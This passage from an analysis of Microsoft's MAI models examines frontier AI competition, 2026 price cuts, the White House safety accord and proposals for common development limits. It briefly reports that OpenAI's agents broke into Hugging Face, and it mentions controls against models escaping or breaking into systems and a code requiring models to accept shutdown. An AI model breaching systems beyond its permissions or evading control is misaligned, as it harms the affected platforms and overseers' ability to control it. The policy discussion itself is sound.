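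MAI could trigger a clause like that most easily in cybersecurity. OpenAI decided in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra might have reached a critical level of ability in that field, and Microsoft's small security model later beat Astra on one security benchmark. That result doesn't show that the two models are equally dangerous, and the clause depends on Microsoft's safeguards as well as its model's ability. The clause may also have changed, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

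### Amazon: a cloud company with its own cheap models

Amazon announced its Nova models in December 2024 and sold them mainly on price. At launch, they were not near the top of the main rankings for general ability. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not attributed a release, a price cut or a pay rise to Nova in any well-known statement, though a private discount for a large customer would not have made the news.

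Of the four companies, Amazon most resembles Microsoft. It rents out computing power, designs its own chips, owns part of Anthropic, a leading laboratory, and sells Anthropic's models alongside its own Nova models. A customer who found Nova too weak could choose Anthropic's Claude from the same catalogue, so Amazon had little need to make Nova the best. Anthropic could lose some routine work to Nova and still gain from Amazon's sales force.

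Microsoft has gone further than Amazon did with its first Nova models. MAI-Base-2 was only months behind OpenAI's best base model, and Suleyman wants MAI to join the top four laboratories. If Microsoft gave up that ambition and kept only its cheap models, Nova would be a good guide to what would happen next.

### Which features provoked a response

The table compares the four entrants with Microsoft. The last column covers roughly the first six months after each entrant's most important move.

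| Entrant | Surprise | Low price | Open weights | Aggressive hiring | Best general result | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (R1) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Level with o1 | Slightly earlier release, perhaps a lower price |
| Meta | Size of its offers | From July 2026 | Not for Muse Spark | Yes | Fourth on the Intelligence Index | Higher pay at OpenAI |
| xAI | Speed of building | From July 2026 | Older models only | Some | First on LMArena | One of three rivals linked to shorter tests |
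| Amazon (Nova) | Little | Yes | No | Little | Well below the leaders | None well known |
| Microsoft (MAI) | Little | Yes | Not part of its sales pitch | Some | Base model close to GPT-5.6 Sol | No clear case |

OpenAI mostly responded to new competitors where they threatened it. Meta was hiring away its researchers, so OpenAI paid researchers more. DeepSeek offered similar answers for less money, so OpenAI promoted a cheap model. A company doesn't seem to need a leading score to draw a response, because neither DeepSeek nor Meta had one when OpenAI reacted.

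Amazon's experience suggests that a low price was not enough by itself. A low price seems to matter when the model is also good enough to replace an expensive one. Open weights increase the threat to the leaders, because any cloud company can then offer the model and compete to run it cheaply. Surprise probably affects how fast and how publicly rivals respond. DeepSeek was no longer a surprise in summer 2026, but it still seems to have influenced OpenAI's prices.

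Microsoft should therefore worry competitors most on price, especially for coding and security work. Its recruitment might have worried Google in 2025, but it was far less aggressive than Meta's. Fortune (2025) reported Chen's estimate that Meta had pursued half of his direct reports. Microsoft's progress has also been little surprise, since reporters wrote about its plan for a large model in 2024 and Suleyman has announced most of MAI's aims well in advance.

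Microsoft's distribution, which the table leaves out, may matter more to rivals than any of the features it lists. DeepSeek had to persuade people to download an app. Microsoft can put a model in front of hundreds of millions of Office and Teams users, so, as The Next Web pointed out, it can take business from OpenAI or Anthropic without winning on benchmarks.

### How rivals have treated MAI

When Microsoft launched MAI-1-preview in August 2025, Albergotti wrote that this created tension with OpenAI, while Suleyman said the goal was to deepen the partnership. Neither remark shows that OpenAI changed its plans. Reports that Microsoft had replaced some of its partners' models in its apps the following July also described no countermove by OpenAI or Anthropic.

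Some of OpenAI's later conduct looks cooperative. It let Microsoft test its base models on OpenAI's internal code, which allowed Suleyman to publish a flattering comparison in November 2026. A company that saw MAI as a serious threat would have had reason to refuse, unless the two companies' agreements required it to help. Anthropic committed to spending tens of billions of dollars on Microsoft's computers after MAI had begun releasing models. It evidently thought the chips were worth more than any harm from paying a competitor.

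OpenAI looked for other suppliers of computing power because it wanted more than any one company could easily supply, not in reaction to MAI. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project with SoftBank and Oracle (Fortune, 2025). By June it had also begun using Google's AI chips, according to media reports cited by Fortune (2025). Both steps came before MAI-1-preview.

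The dates don't quite rule out a connection. OpenAI could have read in spring 2024 that Microsoft was training a large model, and it may have disliked depending on a future competitor for all its chips. In that case, Microsoft's ambition, rather than the quality of any MAI model, helped drive OpenAI towards new suppliers. That could have sped up frontier progress by giving OpenAI more chips in total. But OpenAI would probably have turned to Oracle and Google anyway as it grew.

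It is unknown whether Google offered DeepMind's staff more to stay. Google's frequent Gemini releases are poor evidence that it was responding to MAI, since it was already competing with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Who started the price war

OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices sharply in 2026, and most of the cuts came before Microsoft's cheap coding models. The prices in the table are in dollars per million input and output tokens and come from Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026), *Meta Sparks A Price War* and 凤凰网's *OpenAI和Anthropic开打“价格战”，同日推出“廉价模型”* (2026).

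| Date in 2026 | Event | Input / output |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | OpenAI announces GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model | $1 / $6 |
| Early July | Meta releases Muse Spark 1.1 | $1.25 / $4.25 |
| 24 July | Anthropic announces Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 |
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts the price of GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| 22 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 |
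| 17 November | Microsoft releases MAI Code 2 Flash | 65% of GPT-6 Luna's price |

The price of text input for OpenAI's small model thus fell by 90% in three months. Woolf reproduced the chart that OpenAI used to present the July cut, and noted that without the cut Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on quality for the price. With that chart, OpenAI came close to saying that it had DeepSeek in mind. Stenlund (2026), in *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic*, likewise wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were cutting prices as DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot, won business customers in the United States and Europe. 凤凰网 gave the same explanation for the September cuts, citing data from the cloud company Vercel on growing use of open-weight models.

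Meta may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to cut Luna's price by 80%. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, accused other laboratories of "very high margins", and OpenAI made the cut about three weeks after Meta's launch. But Luna seems to have been slightly cheaper than Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 even before the cut, at $0.21 per task against $0.26 in Artificial Analysis's test, so OpenAI didn't need such a large reduction to beat Meta on price.

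Microsoft's part in this was probably small. It was using MAI models in some of its apps, and it said that a model it had tuned for the consulting firm McKinsey was ten times as cost-efficient as GPT-5.5. OpenAI could have taken either as a warning about what other customers might do. But none of the explanations for the cuts just described mentions Microsoft, and its November models came too late to have caused them.

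Microsoft's models could add to the pressure on prices. After DeepSeek V4 Pro offered better value than Luna, OpenAI cut Luna's price enough to compete again, and it could respond to Microsoft the same way. Microsoft can keep prices low for longer than most companies because profits from Office and Azure can cover any losses, much as Meta's advertising revenue can. But Microsoft has less reason than Meta to start a price war, because it owns a stake in OpenAI.

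### Whether low prices speed up the frontier

Cheaper models could reduce the money available for frontier research or give the leading laboratories more reason to do it. How a price cut affects a laboratory's research funding depends on whether it cut the price because its costs had fallen.

Suppose OpenAI charges $1 for work that costs it $0.15 to provide, for a profit of $0.85. If it cuts the price to $0.20 and its costs stay the same, it makes only $0.05. It would have to sell 17 times as much to earn the same profit, and would need 17 times as many chips. If better software also cuts its costs by 80%, to $0.03, it makes $0.17. It then needs to sell only five times as much, which it can do with the chips it started with.

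In the first case, a price war leaves less profit and fewer chips for research. In the second, it reduces neither, as long as customers want five times as much AI. The 2026 price cuts were probably a mix of the two. 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic's customers paid about 40% less to use Opus 5.5 than its predecessor. The price per token fell by only 20%, which implies that the new model used about a quarter fewer tokens for the same work, so Anthropic also needed fewer chips to do it.

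Research money also comes from investors, not just profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised enormous sums this way, and both were planning to sell shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) noted that the two companies needed to show investors that their businesses could last. If competition from Microsoft made future profits look smaller, they might raise less money and buy fewer chips. But if investors cared more about growth, lower prices could help the companies raise money.

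OpenAI's best model, however, became more expensive while small models became much cheaper. In June, its best model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. By September, its flagship was GPT-6 Astra, which cost $10 and $50. Anthropic charged the same as Astra for Claude Fable 5.1. Customers would still pay a great deal for abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, so a laboratory facing cheap competition had good reason to develop a model that nobody could yet copy. Economists call this escaping competition, and it would make the frontier advance sooner.

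Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, asked whether the September releases were part of a race to the bottom. For frontier research, the danger may be closer to the opposite. If Microsoft can reproduce last season's model at 40% of the price, the leaders earn less from that model and depend more on the next one. They then have less time to recover the cost of each model, and more to lose by delaying a release for extra testing.

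Price competition can also lead engineers to work on making existing abilities cheaper. Anthropic described Opus 5.5 as comparable to Fable 5.1 on most tasks at less than half the price, so at least part of its effort that autumn went into lowering the price of abilities it already had. This work can also help frontier research, because a laboratory that runs its models more cheaply can run more experiments.

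Cheap MAI models are more likely to strengthen the leaders' incentive to stay ahead than to leave them short of money. Microsoft would have to take far more business before its prices had much effect either way, and Chinese developers would put pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices even if MAI did not exist.

### Why silence is weak evidence

Four entrants are too few to show which features of an entrant matter, especially when several features appeared together. DeepSeek's R1 was unexpected, low-priced and open-weight, so nobody can tell what effect each feature would have had alone. Reporters also covered some cases better than others. A leaked memo showed how strongly OpenAI felt about Meta's hiring, but Amazon could have affected a rival without anyone noticing because no similar memo leaked.

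Timing is an unreliable guide to whether a new entrant prompted a rival's release, because the leading laboratories release models so often. OpenAI released a new leading model about every two months between December 2025 and November 2026. Even if its releases are unrelated to an entrant's launch, there is about a 50% chance that one will fall within 30 days after it. With three laboratories releasing independently at that pace, the chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.5³, or 88%. For example, OpenAI released the full version of o1 two days after Amazon announced Nova, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that Nova prompted the release.

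The same problem affects the search for responses to MAI, but the programme's age matters more. MAI-1-preview ranked 13th in August 2025, so rivals had little reason to react to it. Microsoft released its first reasoning model in June 2026. At the start of December, its coding models that come close to OpenAI's in quality had been on sale for less than three weeks. A rival laboratory needs longer than that to lose customers, notice and change a release date.

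The lack of any public sign so far that MAI is making its rivals hurry is only weak evidence that it never will. For a rough calculation, suppose there is a 50% chance that MAI will eventually make them hurry and, if it will, a 30% chance that a public sign would have appeared by now. Seeing no sign lowers the 50% estimate to 41% (0.35/0.85). If MAI had been selling leading models for several years, the chance of having seen a sign might be 80%, and seeing none would lower the estimate to 17% (0.10/0.60).

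Rivals also have reasons to keep quiet. Altman said publicly that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers, while Chen privately compared the departures to a burglary. OpenAI and Anthropic have even more reason to be polite about Microsoft, which rents them chips and sells their models. Their most natural response to MAI would be to offer Microsoft a lower price for the models it still buys, and that discount would appear only in a confidential contract.

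## Whether another frontier developer makes limits harder to agree

Microsoft could make limits on AI development harder to agree even if it never leads a rival to speed up, because it is one more company that would have to accept them or be forced to. Several people proposed such limits in autumn 2026, and six companies signed a weaker safety accord at the White House. Microsoft's chief executive attended the lunch where the companies agreed to the accord, but Microsoft did not sign it.

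### Why the number of developers matters

Suppose five equally capable developers consider a pause. Each developer that pauses loses sales and its lead, which together are worth 6 to it, and makes the world safer by an amount worth 2 to each of the five. If all five pause, each gains 10 and loses 6, so each is better off by 4. But a developer that carries on while the other four pause gains 8 and loses nothing. Each would therefore prefer to carry on while the others pause.

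They can remove this temptation by agreeing that the pause ends for everyone as soon as anyone breaks it. A developer thinking of leaving then compares 4 with 0 and stays. This works only if the others can tell that someone has left. If members check each other, five of them need 20 one-way checks and six need 30. An outside auditor would have only one more company to inspect, but every inspection lets someone see a company's secrets.

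Adding a member also makes it more likely that at least one will break the agreement. If each member has a 95% chance of complying for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all comply is 77% with five members and 74% with six.

A developer that stays outside an agreement to pause matters more the closer it is to the frontier, because the leaders can keep pausing only until the nearest outsider passes them. Suppose, with invented figures, that Microsoft would need five months to pass them and the best Chinese developer would need seven. If the Chinese developer stays out, the pause lasts seven months with Microsoft and five without it. If the Chinese developer needs only four months, including Microsoft doesn't make the pause any longer. If Google stays out, it makes little difference whether either of the others joins.

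Governments can avoid some of these problems by compelling developers instead of asking them. In June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. If a law covers every developer above some threshold, an additional developer requires another inspection and may also lobby against the law. The number of developers is a bigger obstacle to a voluntary agreement, the only kind American companies had signed by the end of 2026.

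### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, listed four layers of control that developers of frontier models should set up:

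1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including its ability to help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and that keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same controls.
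4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety and accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord morally binding. It has no penalties or timetable, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

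A company could meet all four layers while training ever larger models as fast as it liked. The signatories had not agreed to limit development, so Microsoft's absence did not block a limit. The accord is more useful as evidence of which companies the others wanted to include and which wanted to take part.

### Why Microsoft's name is missing

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Microsoft doesn't appear to have explained why. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) still listed only the original six two weeks later, and by early December there was no report that Microsoft had joined.

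Microsoft may have been absent because the organisers did not count it as a frontier developer. In late September its best general model was still MAI-Thinking-1, which was well behind OpenAI's. Microsoft did not announce MAI-Base-2 until two weeks after the lunch. Suleyman had said in June that Microsoft was not yet one of the top laboratories. Amazon, whose Nova models also trailed the leaders, was absent too.

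But Nvidia signed, although it is known for its chips rather than for leading models. The organisers were evidently willing to include a company that mainly supplies the others, and Microsoft supplies them too. Nvidia may have been a special case, though, because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was involved early. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had the idea for the accord during a state dinner the week before, discussed it with Huang, and then sent a draft round. Huang gathered support among the dinner guests.

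Microsoft may simply have run out of time. The companies had only a few days between the idea and the signing, and as a large public company, Microsoft has lawyers who would want to know what an "independent committee of the board" commits it to. That would explain why it did not sign on the day, but not why it hadn't signed two months later.

Microsoft may also have disliked this way of making rules. In July its president, Brad Smith, complained that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules, after the government's abrupt export-control decisions about Anthropic and OpenAI (Stan, 2026, *Brad Smith*). A company that wants clear rules might see little value in a short pledge with no penalties. However, Smith spoke more than two months before the accord existed, so his remarks are weak evidence of what Microsoft thought of the accord.

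Microsoft is less likely to have refused because the terms were too demanding. Deutscher (2026) noted in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six signatories had already adopted several of the accord's practices. Microsoft, which has long had safety reviews and a board of directors, could probably have met most of the terms with little extra work.

### Other lists of frontier developers

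A White House review in 2026 gives some idea of who counted as a frontier developer. In early August the White House finished a voluntary framework under which companies can submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release. It reviewed the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a personal blog post by Goryachev (2026). Microsoft was not among them, but neither was xAI, which had a stronger model than Microsoft at the time.

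On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, which makes Musk's Grok models. They asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The reported defendants are all of the accord's signatories except Nvidia.

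| Date | Event | Companies | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Founding of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body | OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic | Founding member |
| August 2026 | White House review of the testing framework | Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Not named |
| September 2026 | White House accord | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia | Attended, did not sign |
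| November 2026 | Lawsuit to halt frontier development | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX | Not a reported defendant |

The lawsuit is slightly better evidence than the accord of how outsiders saw Microsoft, because Microsoft had no say in whether the plaintiffs named it, and they sued four weeks after it announced MAI-Base-2. But plaintiffs choose defendants they think they can beat. This suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The plaintiffs may have left Microsoft out because they found better quotations from Altman, Amodei and Musk than from Nadella, or because they thought five large companies were enough to fight at once.

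If the plaintiffs won, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX would have to stop while Microsoft could carry on, because a court order normally binds only the parties to a case and those acting together with them. Microsoft would then be the outsider from the simple example, and the others' customers, and perhaps their researchers, would be looking for somewhere to go. The plaintiffs could add Microsoft to the case, but they would first have to see it as a developer worth stopping.

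The first row of the table is surprising because Microsoft helped found the Frontier Model Forum when its most important AI products ran on OpenAI's models, eight months before Suleyman arrived. Three years later it had its own large model but was missing from the other lists. In 2023 Microsoft mattered because it funded OpenAI's work and supplied its computers. By late 2026, training its own models had not yet given it a separate place among the developers.

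### Proposals for an actual limit

In a September 2026 essay, *We must pace the frontier*, Amodei called on the industry to slow the advance of the most capable models. Basu described him as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had expressed a similar view in an essay dated 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at top speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported that Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

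In a November essay on log-perplexity, Pachocki added a way to measure progress and asked developers to accept "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not pass those limits until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them. According to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, developers would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

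Sam Altman supported the idea. In a post quoted by thezvi, he wrote that the signatories of the White House accord had agreed to set standards, and that discussing perplexity could help them do so. If companies end up negotiating limits at the signatories' regular meetings, Microsoft will not take part unless it signs the accord or the signatories invite it. They could then agree on a limit that Microsoft, an important developer, did not help write and has no duty to follow.

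Faisal reported that Suleyman supported the transparency in his reply and added Microsoft's own scores. This was useful, but Microsoft sacrificed very little, because MAI-Base-2's score made the company look closer to the frontier than most people had thought.

A published score shows other developers how far Microsoft has got, but it does not commit Microsoft to a limit. To accept a limit, Microsoft would have to name a score it would not exceed, set conditions for going further, and let somebody check. Suleyman did none of these things in the reply. OpenAI had not named a score either. But its chief scientist and chief executive had both said they wanted common limits, whereas Suleyman had said only that he liked the openness.

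### Where a limit would bind Microsoft

A common limit would affect OpenAI before Microsoft. Suppose developers agreed not to train a base model that scored better than 0.76 on OpenAI's test, where lower is better. OpenAI's released GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761, would be just within the limit, but its unreleased model, at 0.732, would be well past it, so OpenAI would have to give up a model it already had. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 scored 0.819. If Microsoft's next base model improved on it by as much as MAI-Base-2 improved on MAI-Base-1, it would score 0.760. Microsoft could accept the limit without having to change its plans until it had finished one more model.

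This makes Microsoft's consent easy to get at first. It might even welcome a limit, since it could catch up with OpenAI's base models while OpenAI waited. OpenAI would worry about losing its lead, because every follower could keep training up to the limit. A leader gives up more by stopping first as the number of capable followers grows. Once Microsoft caught up, it would have as much to lose from the limit as OpenAI, and it would be harder to persuade to accept a stricter one.

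The choice of measure also matters more for Microsoft than for most developers. If a single training run were capped at 10²⁶ operations, Microsoft could still use about three times as many as it probably used for MAI-Base-2, and could make further progress by finding more efficient methods. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in a personal post quoted by thezvi that perplexity is a better basis for pacing than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from greater efficiency. A developer that reached the frontier with a small cluster might stay under a limit on computing power, but a limit on perplexity would still apply to it.

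A limit on perplexity would not restrict post-training, so Microsoft, like any other developer, could stop at 0.76 and spend the next year on reasoning and agents. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" presumably covers post-training, but someone still has to decide what those measurements are.

Microsoft would be one of the easier developers to check by perplexity, because its scores are already comparable with OpenAI's. Anthropic and Google might first have to agree on a common unit. Anthropic prefers to test what finished models can do, although thezvi complained in November that Anthropic had not named a specific measure. Each new developer adds its own preference, but Microsoft's seems fairly easy to combine with OpenAI's.

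Microsoft already works under one limit on training, the compute threshold in its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI. The agreement shows that Microsoft will accept a limit if it gets enough in return, and that limiting one way of building models gives it a reason to use another.

### What Microsoft has promised to do

In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, Microsoft said it would pause the development and deployment of a model if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. It had made a similar promise at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, along with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and others. Suleyman told Bloomberg in December 2025 that Microsoft would not continue developing a system that might escape its control.

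All these promises depend on how dangerous Microsoft's own model is. Microsoft has made no known promise to slow down if its rivals do. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google paused, Microsoft could continue training without breaking any of its public commitments.

The 2025 framework may restrict Microsoft less while it is behind. When Microsoft judges a model's risk, it considers how much the model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. A model that only matches what OpenAI sells adds little, so Microsoft could reasonably conclude that releasing it makes the world no more dangerous. If the leaders stopped and Microsoft passed them, its next model would give people abilities they could not get elsewhere, and Microsoft's promise to pause would be seriously tested for the first time.

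In September 2026 Microsoft AI also published *Humanist AI in practice*, a draft code of conduct for its models. THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above capability and requires models to accept being shut down. The draft covers how a finished model behaves but not how fast Microsoft should build the next one. A model that always accepts shutdown would make a pause easier to carry out, but Microsoft would still have to decide to pause.

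Other companies' promises are not much better on this point. Altman has said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, as Stanciuc reported, yet OpenAI's own framework let it adjust its safety requirements in response to a rival's release. Microsoft could help by promising to match its rivals' restraint, stopping at some agreed level if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all stop there. The promise would not require Microsoft to change anything today, and it would remove one reason the leaders might give for not going first.

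### What Microsoft could already block

Microsoft's consent to a limit mattered before it trained any large model of its own. It was already one of OpenAI's main suppliers of chips, and Anthropic has since started renting from it too. To enforce a limit through data centres, governments would have needed Microsoft to report what its customers were running or to cut them off. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI also gave it a financial interest in whether OpenAI paused, though a minority stake does not by itself let it decide.

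OpenAI's experience in August 2026 shows why the owner of the chips matters. After finding early signs that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities, the company moved Astra-class models into more secure environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to those models fell by 59%, while the chips allocated to other models rose by 17%. The Next Web reported that the increase offset about 85% of the reduction. These figures imply that the other models had started with almost three times as many chips, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

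The same thing could happen between companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training their largest models, they would have spare chips, many of them in Microsoft's data centres. They might use these chips to serve customers, since they would still have to pay for much of the capacity. But Microsoft could also offer to take some of it back and use it immediately for its MAI programme. Without MAI, Microsoft would have to find another laboratory to rent it to. An agreement that left Microsoft out could therefore give it the chips it needed to catch up.

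MAI also makes Microsoft a less suitable inspector. A cloud company that trains no leading models could monitor its customers' power and chip use and report large training runs without learning anything it could exploit. Microsoft now competes with those customers. Anthropic would have good reason to object if Microsoft's staff examined its training runs closely enough to verify a pause. OpenAI has less to hide from Microsoft, which already has rights to its research, but it would not want an inspector that would benefit if OpenAI paused training. Google has the same conflict of interest, and Amazon has a milder one. A verification scheme could instead use outside inspectors in all three companies' data centres, but that would take longer to arrange than relying on the owners.

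Microsoft's models would also give buyers an alternative during a pause. If the leading laboratories paused without Microsoft, their customers would lose nothing at first, because the existing models would still work and be better than Microsoft's. But once a new MAI model passed them, companies that already use Office and Azure could switch with little effort, and OpenAI and Anthropic would lose more business each month the pause continued. Knowing this in advance, they might agree to a shorter pause or none. Google, Meta and xAI create the same pressure, and in late 2026 they probably created more of it, so MAI matters mainly if those three agree to stop.

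MAI might make a pause easier in one respect. If Microsoft depended entirely on OpenAI, it would have good reason to resist anything that stopped OpenAI's progress, because its own products would stop improving too. With its own models, Microsoft can tolerate a pause at OpenAI and might benefit from one. But it would still have reason to resist a pause that covered MAI, and when a limit has to apply to everyone, that resistance matters more than its tolerance of a pause at OpenAI.
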